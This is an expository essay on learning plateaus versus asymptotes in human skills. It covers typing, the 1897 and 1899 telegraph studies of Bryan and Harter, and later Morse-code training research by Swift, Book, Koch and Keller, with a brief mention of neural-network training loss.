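# Learning Plateaus and Hidden Progress: What a Century of Research on Human Skill Shows, and What It Implies for Monitoring AI

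## What a learning plateau is, and why a flat score is ambiguous

A learning plateau is a stretch of practice in which a learner's score shows little or no gain, with gains before and after it. Suppose a student typist tests her speed every evening. Her score rose for ten weeks, but for the past month it has stayed at about 40 words a minute, although she practises as long as ever. She could carry on, change the way she types, take a week off or accept 40 as her limit. The right choice depends on why her score is flat, and she cannot tell that from the score itself.

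Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1890s, when William Bryan and Noble Harter charted the progress of telegraph operators. In *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, Gray (2017) describes an early dispute over whether plateaus are real, a mid-century dispute over whether learning ever levels off permanently, and a concern from the 1980s that experienced people settle well below the level they could reach. People who train and monitor AI systems face a similar problem whenever a system's score stops changing.

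### The curve and its limit

A learning curve plots a performance score against the amount of practice or training. Howard, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research*, break it into a vertical axis for achievement, a horizontal axis for effort and a mathematical function that links the two. In their typical curve a beginner often makes little headway at first, then improves quickly, then gains less and less from each further hour. (Everyday talk of a "steep learning curve" gets the graph backwards: a steep curve means fast learning.)

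The level that a curve approaches and does not pass under the same conditions is its asymptote. Clarke and Hunt (2025), in *Learn More From Your Data With Asymptotic Regression*, give one of the simplest formulas for such a curve:

μ = a − (a − b)ρᵗ

Here μ is the expected score after t units of practice, b is the score at the start, a is the asymptote, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each unit of practice multiplies the gap between the expected score and the asymptote by ρ, so the gap shrinks but never closes. Suppose the typist began at 10 words a minute, her asymptote is 41, and ρ is 0.95 per day. After 70 days she types 40.1 words a minute, and after 100 days 40.8. She is still improving, but she would not notice a gain of less than one word a minute over a month because her evening test scores ordinarily vary by more than that.

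The rate of improvement on a curve of this form can only fall, so the curve cannot represent a pause followed by fresh gains. Clarke and Hunt recommend it only for data that move steadily towards a limit. Fitting it to the typist's first hundred days gives an asymptote near 41, whether or not she is about to improve.

Even where the formula fits the data, the limit can be much further off than the latest scores suggest. Draheim, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, had 265 naval flight students and enlisted sailors take the US Navy's aircraft-tracking tests six times over two days. On both tracking tasks, the average gain was statistically significant from the fourth attempt to the fifth, but not from the third to the fourth or from the fifth to the sixth. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to a finer measure, the distance between cursor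 and target. They estimated that the average person had come only 62% of the way to the limit, though the last two scores alone might suggest that learning had finished. Getting 90% of the way would take about 16 attempts. They call the estimates for individuals imprecise, because six attempts are few for such a slow process, but the group as a whole was plainly still improving.

### Plateau or asymptote

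A flat stretch counts as a plateau only if gains follow it. The typist, a month in, has seen no such gains yet, so she knows only that her score is flat. She can find out whether she is on a plateau or close to her asymptote by waiting or by running a test.

Researchers who need to identify a plateau during practice use a working rule. *Personalized practice dosages may improve motor learning in older adults* applied one to a reaction-time task. After each trial, a computer program fitted a straight line to the person's latest 12 response times to detect when they levelled off. One group stopped practising at that point, while another continued until they had done twice as many trials. A rule like this detects a flat stretch but doesn't show whether improvement has paused or ended, and a longer or shorter window would place the plateau elsewhere.

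Gray insists on distinguishing plateaus from asymptotes because they raise different questions and are overcome in different ways. A plateau is a "spurious limit", while an asymptote is a real one. In a summary of his article, the newsletter Performance Science Digest counts the high jump before athletes learned to go over backwards as a plateau, and puts a 100-metre sprint in under eight seconds beyond an asymptote. When a learner is on a plateau, it makes sense to ask whether further gains are worth the hours to her and whether she knows how to achieve them. Those questions don't help at an asymptote, where by definition she can't improve unless the conditions change, for example through a better keyboard or a different task.

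Researchers have disagreed about the remedy even for plateaus. Those who studied people working with computers blamed the systems and described a "paradox of the active user", in which users are too busy getting things done to learn the faster commands. Laboratory psychologists blamed the training and recommended deliberate practice, which is effortful repetition with expert feedback.

Mistaking a plateau for an asymptote is worse than the reverse. The typist stops trying, so her score stays at 40, which seems to confirm that she had reached her limit. If she mistakes an asymptote for a plateau, she only wastes some evenings practising. This is a good reason to follow the advice of the behaviour analyst Lattal, in *The Learning Curve*, not to believe in an asymptote until someone has experimented with ways to shift it.

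### Performance and learning

Psychologists have good reasons to separate learning from the score, though the two have so far stood for much the same thing here. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge, the kind that support long-term retention and use in new situations. Performance, such as the typist's evening figure, is what an observer can measure during or just after practice, including temporary fluctuations.

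Experiments show that people can learn while their scores stay flat, and that rising scores do not prove they are learning. In a 1929 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, William Krueger had people study lists of words until they could recall every one. Some stopped there, while others went on until they had done twice as many study trials, even though their scores could not rise any further. On tests up to 28 days later, the second group remembered more. Conversely, people who practise one thing in a single block usually score better during training than people who spread the same practice out, but they usually retain less.

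Hidden progress is a narrower idea than learning. It means change that contributes to later improvement but does not yet show in the score being watched. Krueger's extra trials made a memory last, which can be described without the idea of hidden progress. To claim hidden progress for the typist, one would have to show that something changed during the flat month and that this change helped produce the later gains. The second is much harder to show, because almost anything measured before an improvement can look like its cause afterwards.

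### Six readings of a flat stretch

The typist's month allows at least six readings. They can be true together, which is one reason why arguments about plateaus last so long.

Parts of a skill may still be improving while the overall score is flat. Typing speed, for example, depends on reading ahead, finding the keys, moving the fingers and correcting slips. If a typist finds the keys faster but makes more slips, her overall speed may not change. Bryan and Harter explained their telegraphers' plateaus in a similar way. To test this explanation, researchers can measure each part of the skill separately throughout the plateau. They also need evidence that improvement in a part helps end the plateau. For instance, learners who improve more on that part might leave the plateau sooner, or practicing it alone might shorten the plateau.

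She may instead have got as far as her method allows. A person who types with two fingers can become very good at it and still be slow. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes many plateaus this way. The learner has mastered a strategy that works but is not the best available, and switching to a better one may lower the score before raising it. To check for this, we would record how she types as well as how fast.

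*Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* (Destefano and Gray, 2016) uses records of that kind from Space Fortress, a video game built for research. One player's total score was flat from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and rose sharply in hour 20. In hour 19 the player steered and aimed worse, yet destroyed as many targets as before. Destefano and Gray inferred that the player was working out a new flight pattern. If they had seen only the total score, they would have attributed the dip to a poor night's sleep.

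A score may go flat because effort or demand has dropped. The forum post *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off* reports the psychologist Anders Ericsson's view that most people practise a skill until they can do it adequately for their purposes. If 40 words a minute is enough for the typist's essays, her practice may have turned into routine without her noticing. This is easy to test by offering her a prize or setting a deadline that requires 50. If her speed jumped the same evening, that would mean she already had the capacity but had not been using it. A slow climb over several weeks would suggest that she had begun to learn again.

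Fatigue can hide learning that has already happened. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a 1954 experiment in which Jack Adams and Bradley Reynolds had Air Force trainees keep a wand on a target on a revolving wheel, with rests of different lengths between trials. A test after recovery showed that the trainees had learned even when tiredness had reduced or stopped their gains during practice. The typist can therefore check for fatigue by resting and testing again, though rest may do more than remove tiredness. Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues (2024), in *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*, note that people whose scores have levelled off within a session may improve further after a long delay, and they studied intervals of 24 to 48 hours. A better score after an hour's break is consistent with fatigue, but one that appears only the next day could come from learning that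 continued after practice ended. Fatigue also explains a flat score over one evening more easily than over a month, unless her schedule never gives her time to recover.

A score can miss a change in skill because the test has a ceiling or because it gets harder as the learner improves. *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Exergame Metrics Among Older Adults With Mild Neurocognitive Disorder*, which analysed games that players control with body movements, reported that some scores levelled off sharply and others fell. When the researchers looked at each difficulty level separately, they found that the plateaus did not necessarily mean that improvement had stopped. The tasks had become harder, and the scoring did not give enough credit for that. *The Learning Curve of Endoscopic Lumbar Interbody Fusion*, a review of studies of a spinal operation, suggests that after a surgeon's curve first levels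 off, it may stay flat, rise again or decline, and links the decline to harder cases. The evidence for these patterns is thin, and the review offers them as hypotheses. A simple check for the typist is to retype a passage from two months ago and compare the times.

Finally, she may be learning nothing overall. She may have reached the limit of her performance, or she may forget as much between sessions as she gains during them. The blog essay *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* proposes the second explanation for skill plateaus in general. This possibility is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that learning is absent.

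Wen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *To learn or not to learn*, tested for learning in 4,661 records from a home exercise device for people with conditions such as stroke. Each record covered one person practising one arm or hand exercise on at least 50 days. Their model treats a day's performance as the sum of a memory, which builds up with practice and fades over time, and a passing effect of that day's repetitions. Including the memory fit the data significantly better than leaving it out in 38.3% of the records, which the researchers classed as learning. In the other 61.7%, it made almost no difference. In 9.7% of these non-learning records, scores were repeatedly near the top of the range for the exercise, which left little room to improve.

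Wen and colleagues call the remainder true non-learning, but their measure can't support a claim that strong. They scored repetitions per second, so a patient whose movements became smoother or less painful at the same pace would count as a non-learner. Their result rules out a detectable, lasting gain in speed for those records, but not other kinds of change.

The same limit applies to the typist. One good result on a test taken after rest, an old passage or a component drill would refute the claim that she has learned nothing since the flat month began. Repeated bad results would only make that claim more likely, by an amount that depends on how many other explanations for the flat score she has properly tested.

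### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of research can each separate some of these readings, but not all. Field observation began with the telegraph operators, whom Bryan and Harter tested over months of ordinary training. Later studies trained new learners in similar skills under closer control to see whether the plateau would reappear. Other experiments test whether practice combines small elements, such as letters or keystrokes, into larger units. Statistical work examines how averaging many people or choosing a different scoring scale changes the shape of a curve.

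Researchers can use records of individuals, many from games that log every action, to look for the moment when a person changes method. Probe tests alter the conditions, for instance by adding a reward or a delay, to reveal learning that the routine score misses. The newest evidence comes from neural networks. With a network, unlike with a typist, researchers can measure the internals directly while the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) stays flat.

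## The telegraph studies of 1897 and 1899

Psychology's best-known early plateaus come from people learning telegraphy. In 1897, William Bryan, a psychologist at Indiana University, and his student Noble Harter, who had worked as a telegrapher, reported that learners' progress could stall for weeks and then resume. Their 1899 explanation introduced the idea of hidden progress, that learners who seem stuck on whole messages may still be getting better at the letters and words inside them.

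### The telegrapher's task

A telegrapher sends a message by pressing a key that closes an electric circuit. Short and long presses make dots and dashes, and each letter has its own pattern. At the other end of the line, the current works a sounder, an electromagnet that pulls a metal arm down with a click and releases it with another. The receiver tells a dot from a dash by the time between the two clicks. Samuel Morse and Alfred Vail had built a telegraph that recorded its messages (Calvert, 2026, *The Electromagnetic Telegraph*), but operators learned to read the clicks by ear and write the message down as it came.

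A telegraph sender can see the whole message, sets the pace and can slow down before an awkward word. The receiver has to keep up with the sender. If she stops to puzzle over one letter, she misses the next, so a small weakness can make her lose a whole word. Bryan and Harter measured both sending and receiving in letters per minute, so they could draw the two curves on one chart.

### Sending rises steadily, receiving stalls

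For the 1897 study, Bryan and Harter interviewed 37 operators about how they had learned, tested working operators, and charted students' progress. The study became famous for its learning curves of two students in Brookville, Indiana, who took weekly tests of sending and receiving.

Their sending improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly, much like the curve in the previous section that approaches its asymptote. Their receiving improved more slowly, stayed flat for weeks at a little below the speed of ordinary main-line traffic, and then improved again. Mullins (1992), in *Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy*, a report for the US Army, notes that Bryan and Harter found plateaus in the receiving curves but not in the sending curves.

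According to Mullins, novices could send better than they could receive, while experts could receive better than they could send. A plausible reason is that the speed of the hand limits sending but not listening. A learner whose fingers are already near their top speed may still be able to improve a lot at listening, which gives the receiving curve more room for a late rise.

Operators consistently remembered that rise as sudden. They told Bryan and Harter that near the end of the plateau, main-line traffic still sounded to a student like "senseless clatter", and that within a few days the student could understand it. But comprehension can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a student catches each letter with the same probability, and needs all five letters to catch a five-letter word. Going from 50% to 60% of the letters raises her share of whole words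 from 3% to 8%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 33% to 59%. She gains ten percentage points in letters each time, but only the later gain would feel like a breakthrough.

The curves may also differ simply because students practiced receiving for fewer hours or less attentively than sending, which would have little to do with how the ear learns a code. Mullins reports that learners seemed to enjoy sending but treated practice in receiving as "painful and fatiguing drudgery". Bryan and Harter's charts track progress by week, so they cannot show whether a student worked as hard at one skill as at the other.

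### Operators who stopped at the speed of the job

Bryan and Harter found that working operators could go for years without improving. Many received messages at about the rate their job required and got no faster, although they did it all day. Some later had to reach a higher rate to qualify for a different position, and they did so easily, according to Mullins. Bryan and Harter concluded that years of daily practice at the usual speed would not bring an operator to his maximum speed.

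This may be the most useful observation in the 1897 article, because it distinguishes practice from mere repetition. These men had received far more code than any student, but their speed changed when the demands on them changed. In the previous section's terms, their curves had looked like asymptotes but were plateaus.

Matuschak's *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop* describes a parallel from 1896. Gustav Aschaffenburg, who was studying the effect of alcohol on work, gave experienced typesetters a speed test every day. They got faster from day to day with no other inducement. They already set type for a living, so a short daily test can have added very little practice. More likely, the test gave them a reason to try.

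Neither case shows whether the faster workers had learned something new or only used an ability they already had. How quickly an operator reached the new rate would be a clue, but the interviews include no weekly scores from before and after a change of post.

Success stories were also easier to collect than failures. An operator who tried for a faster post and could not keep up would have stayed where he was, looking like a man who had never tried. Bryan and Harter knew of weak operators whom employers tolerated for years and finally dismissed because they never got far enough above the minimum. For some of those men, the speed the job required may have been close to a true limit. The finding therefore holds for an unknown share of operators, but it does show that a curve can stay level for years below its asymptote.

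### Letters, words and connected text

The students' plateau needed another explanation, since they could not get the better jobs without reaching main-line speed. In 1899 Bryan and Harter tried to break the receiving score into its parts by testing another Brookville learner each week on three kinds of material: letters that did not form words, words that did not form sentences, and ordinary connected text.

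The three kinds of material differ in what a skilled receiver can use to take them down. With a string of unrelated letters, she has to identify each one from its clicks. With unconnected words, she can also use her knowledge of spelling and of how common words sound in code. Connected text lets her use grammar and meaning as well. Suppose a learner takes down 50 letters a minute from random strings, 60 from unconnected words and 80 from connected text. The first 10 extra letters a minute come from knowing words, and the next 20 come from knowing how words go together. If the gap between the curves for words and connected text widens over several months, her knowledge of phrases and sentences is helping her more.

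These were component measures, a very good idea for the 1890s. Bryan and Harter also found that operators received messages in cipher more slowly and less accurately than natural words, as Mullins notes. This fits the same pattern, because a cipher removes nearly all the help operators get from language.

Guessing from context could also produce the gaps. A receiver who hears "telegrap" and misses the next letter can fill it in without having learned to hear "telegraph" as a single sound. Such guessing raises the score on words and sentences, just as a true word habit would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to look for signs that the receiver handles the word as one unit, for example by checking where she pauses or makes mistakes.

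Bryan and Harter concluded from the three curves that skill with letters, words and connected text grew together from an early stage, though at different rates. For many months, they wrote, learners improved mainly at letters and words, and their speed on connected text depended chiefly on those skills. Learners gained rapidly from the larger patterns of language only once their letter and word habits were well fixed.

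### The hierarchy of habits

Bryan and Harter called their explanation a hierarchy of habits. They used "habit" to mean something the learner has practiced until it works as a unit and no longer has to be assembled from its parts. Higher habits are made up of lower ones, so letter habits are elements of word habits, and word habits are elements of phrase habits.

A beginner starts by working out letters. She hears a pattern of clicks, searches her memory for the matching letter and writes it down, which takes all her attention. With repetition, she no longer has to search, and the pattern sounds like its letter. Common words soon begin to have their own sounds too. Bryan and Harter saw no separate plateau between letters and words, because learners were acquiring both at once.

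During the plateau, the learner knows her letters and many words but is not getting much faster at them, and they still take some of her attention. To use larger patterns, she would have to remember the beginning of a phrase while its end arrives, and she doesn't have enough attention left to do that. Bryan and Harter described the lower habits at this stage as "approaching their maximum development" without yet being automatic enough to free attention for higher ones. Once more practice lets her take in words without effort, she starts to follow phrases, and her speed on connected text rises.

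Experts at the top of the hierarchy barely notice the code. Bryan and Harter reported that good operators liked to write several words behind the sounder, which gave them each word's context before they had to write it down. Some could take down a clear message while thinking about something else.

The explanation depends on the difference between being fast and being automatic. Two students may both identify 60 letters a minute, and so get the same score on a speed test, even though one needs all her concentration and the other can listen to a conversation at the same time. On Bryan and Harter's theory, only the second student is ready to leave the plateau.

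A plateau should therefore last as long as it takes to make the lower habits automatic. Bryan and Harter did not test this by giving one group of stalled learners extra drill in letters and common words, giving another group the same hours on connected text, and comparing which group started improving first.

Watson (2002) gives a slightly different version of the theory in *Re*, a message to a mailing list on hearing research. In this version, the operators transcribe letter by letter until they can get no faster that way, and then learn to listen for larger patterns. The learner leaves the plateau by changing her method, whereas in the 1899 version she leaves it when her attention becomes free. The two versions therefore imply different advice for a stalled student. If her method is the problem, she should start listening for whole words now. If her attention is the problem, she will fail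 at that until the letters have become effortless, so she should keep drilling them. A learner stuck with a poor method may be making no hidden progress, while the attention account requires that something in her is still changing.

The theory does not easily explain why the sending curve rose smoothly. Bryan and Harter believed that senders also climb a hierarchy, from single dots and dashes to letters, words and phrases, so one would expect their progress to stall while the lower habits became automatic. They could answer that a sender reads ahead at her own pace and so never runs short of attention as a receiver does, or that her hand reaches its limit before larger units can help. Both answers are reasonable, but neither came from a test, and the theory explains little if it predicts plateaus only where they have already been found.

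### Did the parts improve while the whole stood still?

Hidden progress of the kind Bryan and Harter had in mind requires speed on letters or words to improve while speed on connected text stays flat. The 1897 curves cannot show this because they contain only overall speeds for sending and receiving, so the evidence comes entirely from the single learner in the 1899 study.

Bryan and Harter's description of his curves does not match the required pattern. They wrote that most of his gains over many months were in letters and words, but his speed on connected text was also improving for long stretches of those months. They also held that speed on connected text then depended mainly on speed with letters and words. If so, a large gain on letters should have raised his speed on connected text almost at once, and there would have been no plateau. The letter and word curves can therefore have risen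 only slightly during a flat stretch, unless something else worsened enough to cancel the gain. Their phrase about lower habits nearing their maximum also suggests that these gains were small.

Weekly tests of one person are a poor way to detect a slight rise. Suppose his score for letters was rising by one letter a minute each week, and the tests scattered around that trend with a standard deviation of five. A straight line fitted to eight weekly tests would have a standard error of about 0.8 letters a minute per week. The data would then typically be compatible with anything from a weekly loss of about one letter a minute to a weekly gain of about three. The same uncertainty applies to the curve for connected text, which might be rising slowly while it looks level. To establish hidden progress, Bryan and Harter needed to show that the curve for letters was rising while the curve for connected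 text was not, but they published no estimate of the scatter in either.

The 1899 curves therefore leave open whether letters and words kept improving during a plateau in connected text. The progress that matters most in the theory is a fall in the attention each letter takes, and none of the three tests measured attention. One way to measure it is to send letters at a fixed, comfortable speed while the learner does a second task, such as adding numbers. If her sums improved from week to week while her receiving speed stayed the same, the letters would be taking less of her attention. Without a measure of that kind, the theory is compatible with any letter curve, because a rising curve can be explained as the lower habits still developing and a flat one as those habits becoming automatic in a way the curve doesn't show.

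### What else could have flattened the curve

The students were learning in ordinary conditions, which is both the appeal of the studies and their main weakness. No experimenter fixed how many hours they practised, how much of that time they spent receiving, or how fast and clear the code was. A chart of progress by week doesn't show these differences. If a student listened for ten hours a week in March and four in April, her curve would flatten in April, but it might have kept rising if plotted against hours.

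The height of the plateau suggests one way practice may have changed. The students stalled a little below main-line speed. Below that speed, a learner cannot follow the traffic passing through the office, so she depends on someone willing to send to her slowly. Once she can keep up, she can practise on every message on the line, all day and in connected text. Her curve would then turn sharply upwards even if nothing special had happened to her letter habits. In an office with slower traffic, the plateau should be lower if it depends on access to practice, but at about the same height if it depends on how automatic the letters are, as Bryan and Harter's theory holds.

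Receiving scores also depended on the sender, and operators varied a good deal in how they sent. Less distinct signals, or a few weeks of harder passages, could hold scores down for a while. Students were tested only once a week, so three or four poor results in a row would span most of a month. Weekly testing also limits how precisely the curves can show the end of a plateau. A student who improved greatly between one Saturday and the next might have done so overnight or a little each day.

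When scores rise slowly and vary from test to test, some flat stretches will appear by chance. The usual check is to estimate how often a steadily improving learner would show a pause as long as the one observed. Bryan and Harter did not run this check, and the methods for it hardly existed in 1899. Watson thinks the plateaus are, statistically, "more in the eye of the beholder", though he still calls the data remarkable.

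Data from more learners would have helped with nearly all of these problems. A plateau caused by the structure of the skill should appear at a similar stage in each learner, while chance pauses, bad weeks and changes in office routine would fall at different points. The published weekly curves cover three students in one Indiana town. Mullins, reviewing later work, writes that other researchers could not replicate the plateaus.

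## Attempts to find the plateau again, 1903 to 1958

Bryan and Harter's weekly curves came from only three students, so over the next sixty years psychologists trained more people in juggling, typewriting and Morse code to see whether they stalled too. Some of the learners stalled, but not all. In 1958 Fred Keller, a Columbia University psychologist who had developed a way of teaching Morse code to the armed forces, published an article on the subject called *The Phantom Plateau*.

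The dispute mixes up three claims. The first is that plateaus never occur, which a single well-measured plateau would refute. The second is that plateaus occur but are not a necessary stage, and a single expert who never stalled would show that they are not necessary. The third is that plateaus may be common, but Bryan and Harter's hierarchy of habits is the wrong explanation for them, and neither of those observations would settle that.

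### Flagging effort at the typewriter

Edgar Swift, another American psychologist, began in 1903 with juggling. His learners kept two balls going with one hand, and he counted their catches until they missed. They improved slowly at first and faster later. That slow start is not a plateau, because no gains come before it. Counting catches also makes the early progress look slower than it was. A juggler who improves from making 50% of her catches to 60% goes from an average of one catch before a miss to one and a half, but improving from 80% to 90% takes her from four catches to nine.

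Swift's typewriting study of 1904 did produce flat stretches. One learner copied as many words as possible for an hour a day over fifty days, and Swift recorded the daily word count along with the learner's own observations. According to Ogden's summary in *Literaturbericht*, a review column in a German journal, Swift took the plateaus to be periods of recovery and of fading enthusiasm. He also found that lower habits passed into higher ones gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the sudden release from the plateau that telegraph operators remembered.

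Recovery and fading enthusiasm are different causes, but a word count and one person's introspection can't separate them. The difference matters because a tired learner needs rest, while a bored one needs a reason to try. Swift observed that a learner's maximum effort varies and is sometimes beyond her control, so even an honest report that she is trying as hard as ever doesn't rule out a drop in effort. Ogden thought the study rather trivial because Swift had not tried to separate the factors that contribute to skill.

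Swift concluded that new abilities are already fairly well developed before the learner notices them. This would be hidden progress only if the gain were also missing from the learner's word count, and a learner can fail to notice a gain that the count already shows.

William Book's *The Psychology of Skill* (1908), a book-length study of typewriting, also reported flat stretches and attributed them to lapses of attention and effort. Yet Book kept an important part of Bryan and Harter's theory. Mullins credits him with the idea that typists progress from single letters to larger units such as words and phrases. Book's position shows that a hierarchy of skills need not cause plateaus. A typist may build larger units throughout her training, and her speed may stall only in the weeks when she stops trying hard.

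Flagging effort is easy to blame for a plateau after the fact, because a plateau can also make effort flag. A learner who sees the same score every evening for two weeks is likely to become discouraged. Daily notes would support Swift and Book if they showed enthusiasm dropping several days before the score levelled off. If the score levelled off first, boredom might still have prolonged the plateau, but something else must have started it.

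### Parts learned in turn, and methods in conflict

In *The Acquisition of Skill* (1916), William Batson linked plateaus to tasks whose parts people learn separately. A juggler might work on her throws for two weeks before turning to her catches. This resembles Bryan and Harter's account, except that neither part is built out of the other. A coach could therefore prevent the plateau by having her alternate between throwing and catching.

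Learning the parts of a skill in turn does not by itself flatten the score. If a learner's throws improve and the ball becomes easier to catch, she makes more catches even while her catching skill stays the same. Her score goes flat only if her catching is so weak that better throws don't help, or if attending to the throws makes her catching worse. To tell whether either happened, an experimenter would need separate scores for throwing and catching.

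Psychologists also suspected that conflicts between old and new methods could cause plateaus. A typist who has begun to use all her fingers still reaches for some keys with the two she used before, and each habit interferes with the other. Her speed may stay level for a while because this interference cancels the gains from the new method. The causes of plateaus were still an open question when Kao (1937) published the monograph *Plateaus and the curve of learning in motor skill*.

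Under all of these explanations, a plateau is avoidable. A keen, rested learner who practises all the parts and sticks to one good method should not have one. In Bryan and Harter's theory, by contrast, every receiver reaches a plateau because she has to wait for her lower habits to become automatic.

### Four kinds of message

Rees Tulloss returned to telegraphy in his 1918 Harvard doctoral thesis, comparing how well people received sentences, unrelated words, nonsense and random letters. Mullins, citing a 1943 review by the psychologist Donald Taylor, reports that Tulloss found little difference among the four, and gives this as an example of why the plateau came into doubt.

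The comparison tests the hierarchy more directly than it tests the plateau. Receivers with word and phrase habits should take down words faster than random letters, and sentences faster still. If these advantages get a student past the plateau, they should be large by the time she is good. Tulloss's result suggests that his receivers worked letter by letter whatever the message. If so, the time needed to form higher habits cannot explain a stall in their progress.

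How much this weakens the theory depends on how skilled the receivers were. Bryan and Harter thought the large gains from phrases came late in training, so they would expect sentences to give a beginner little advantage over unrelated words. But they would expect words to have an advantage over random letters fairly early, and Tulloss's finding that even this difference was small is harder to reconcile with their theory.

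The test itself can also hide a difference. A receiver will score the same on all four materials if the code is slow enough for her to catch every letter, or if she can hear it faster than she can write, because her writing speed then limits her score. The fairest comparison is to raise the speed for each kind of message until she starts to make mistakes, and record that speed.

Bryan and Harter's learner in 1899 did show different curves for letters, words and connected text. Both results may be correct. A student in a telegraph office hears the same phrases every day and learns to expect them, while someone who trains on varied or meaningless material has less reason to rely on context. If that explains the difference, the hierarchy would be something some telegraphers acquire from their surroundings, and a person could receive code well without much of it.

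### A barrier made by slow teaching

Ludwig Koch, a psychologist at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, made the most detailed argument that teachers create the plateau. His dissertation, *Occupational psychology study of the activity of recording Morse code* (1936), investigated how radio operators hear code and how best to train them. He started from Gestalt psychology, which held that people perceive wholes before parts. A soldier, for example, recognises a bugle call by its overall shape rather than note by note. Koch thought a good operator hears each Morse letter in the same way.

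Whether a listener can hear a Morse letter as a single sound depends on how fast it is sent. Under the international rules, a dash lasts as long as three dots, with a gap of one dot inside a letter and three between letters. By Koch's figure for the average letter, a dot lasts about a fifth of a second at 25 letters a minute, and a dash about six tenths. The letter Q, which is two dashes, a dot and another dash, takes 2.7 seconds at that rate and 1.4 seconds at 50 letters a minute. Koch argued that below about 50 letters a minute, or ten five-letter words, the listener no longer hears the letter as a whole, only a series of separate tones.

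A beginner who learns at the slower speed can still cope by counting dots and dashes. She counts two dashes, a dot and a dash, finds that pattern on the chart she has memorized, and writes Q. If this takes her a second and a half per letter, she can manage 40 letters a minute. With practice she might cut the time to 1.3 seconds and reach 46. She can save very little time after that, so her curve flattens just below ten words a minute. To go faster, she has to stop counting and relearn the whole alphabet as sounds. Koch's remedy was to train people above the critical speed from the first day, so that they would never have to relearn it.

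Koch's account and Watson's version of the telegraph theory both imply that a stalled learner should change her method at once. More drill at her present speed may make her faster at counting, but that is not hidden progress, because it does not contribute to the later gains and may make the old habit harder to drop.

Koch's timing experiment tested the idea indirectly. Four experienced operators sent the same ten letters at different speeds, listening to themselves through headphones, while a lever marked each press on a moving strip of paper. Koch reasoned that they would use whatever rhythm sounded right to them. At the slowest speeds, their dashes were generally three or four times as long as their dots, and one operator's were eight times as long, so the official proportions evidently did not sound right to everyone at that pace. This is modest evidence about how beginners listen, because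 there were only four operators, all of them experienced, and their timing may have varied at low speed for reasons unrelated to what they heard.

The training method is better known than the experiment behind it. According to the Long Island CW Club's *Executive Summary Koch 1936* (2022) (CW is radio amateurs' name for Morse), students began with two letters at 12 words a minute. They added another only when they were getting about 90% right, and worked towards 20 words a minute once they had learned the whole alphabet. Koch preferred half an hour of practice in the morning and another in the afternoon. His first group reached his standard in 27 half-hours. A second group, which at first heard dots and dashes at different pitches, took 24. Taylor doubted in his 1943 review that this difference was significant, and Koch had also moved some easy letters to the start of the course.

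The two-group comparison cannot show whether slow teaching causes a plateau, because Koch varied only the pitch and the order of the letters. The right experiment would be to teach one group at 5 words a minute and a similar group at 12, for the same number of hours, and continue until both could receive 20. If Koch was right, the slow group should stall near 10 words a minute and the fast group should pass that speed without a pause.

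Reports from radio amateurs partly support him. Humphrey (1974), in *How to Break the 10-Words-Per-Minute Code Barrier*, considers an amateur lucky if he does not "plateau out" at around 10 words per minute, which is close to Koch's threshold. For decades American licences required only five words a minute, and the Long Island CW Club's *Human Performance in Morse Code Acquisition* (2025) blames this requirement for the habit of counting from charts. The club adds that many people who learned that way still became fluent, so if slow teaching does create a barrier, learners can get past it.

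The club's experience with its own students fits Koch's claims less well. In another account, the Long Island CW Club reports that its graduates had trouble getting beyond a level it calls 20/6, in which each letter is sounded at 20 words a minute but long gaps bring the overall rate down to six. Students got stuck even though the letters were sounded at twice Koch's critical speed. Some instructors responded by sounding the letters even faster, which made matters worse. The club quotes Thomas Edison's remark of 1902 that learners have trouble with how quickly letters follow one another, not with the speed of each letter. A student may hear every letter as a whole and still be unable to write one down while the next is being sounded.

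### The sticking point in Keller's training

Keller's work during the Second World War points to the same difficulty. His "code-voice" method drilled students in matching signals to letters. The instructor sent a signal, paused while the student wrote down a letter, and then said the correct one aloud. *Learning Morse Code Characters*, a US Army study that partly repeated his work, describes the spoken answer as feedback that reinforces the student's response. Keller's students found out whether they were right after every letter, whereas Bryan and Harter's learners might not have found out until the end of a message.

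According to Mullins, Keller found only one point of difficulty, the step up to five words a minute. At that speed the signals came closer together, and the instructor now identified them only at the end of a sequence. A student who knew every letter could still do worse, because she now had to write while listening and waited longer to be corrected.

Keller proposed four ways to smooth the step:

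- Cut the pause for writing from three seconds to two until students had mastered the shorter interval.
- Demand a higher standard at three seconds, so that students over-learned the letters and answered faster.
- Send the signals in pairs at the five-word rate, but keep the three-second pause.
- Leave out the spoken answer on some trials while the code was still slow.

These remedies are based on the view that the course causes the trouble. If a better-designed course removed the sticking point, that would be good evidence that learners don't have to go through it. Even so, students on the original course had a real problem, and a weekly test that moved them up to the harder task would have recorded it as a stall or a drop.

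The US Army Signal Corps' *Instructions for Learning International Morse Characters* (1943) included a similar step. Students first learned to recognise the letters, then practised for higher speeds. The two approved methods used recorded tapes or phonograph records. If a few weeks of bad sending caused some of Bryan and Harter's plateaus, those plateaus would not reappear in a class that learned from recordings.

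Taylor's review also contains some evidence against a separate late stage in receiving. Koch had suspected that how quickly a man learns his first few letters predicts how well he will eventually receive, and Taylor judged a test of this kind the best available for selecting trainees. If expert receiving depended mostly on phrase habits that develop months later, one might expect performance in the first hour to predict it less well. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone who learns letters quickly may also learn phrases quickly.

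### What the missing plateaus prove

In *The Phantom Plateau*, Keller argued that later research on Morse code gave Bryan and Harter's curve no solid support. By then textbooks had been reproducing the curve for half a century. Their writers had little contrary evidence to cite, because Tulloss never published his thesis and Koch wrote in German. The curve also matched what many readers remembered from learning to type or play the piano, came with an attractive explanation, and gave textbook writers more to illustrate than a study in which everyone improved smoothly.

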